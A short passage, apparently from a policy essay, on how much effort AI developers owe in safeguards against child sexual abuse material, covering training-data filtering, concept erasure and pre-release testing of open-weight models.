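Serious discouragement is a suitable standard for safeguards that stop most people but not the most determined. It is harder to accept for CSAM, where one failure can harm a real child. Bogen and colleagues say that removing illegal images from the training data may be necessary, but is not sufficient.

What counts as reasonable effort also depends on how the developer releases the model. The developer of an open-weight model has to filter the training data, erase concepts and test the result before publishing the weights. If the tests show that modest retraining restores a dangerous ability, the developer can still withhold the weights.
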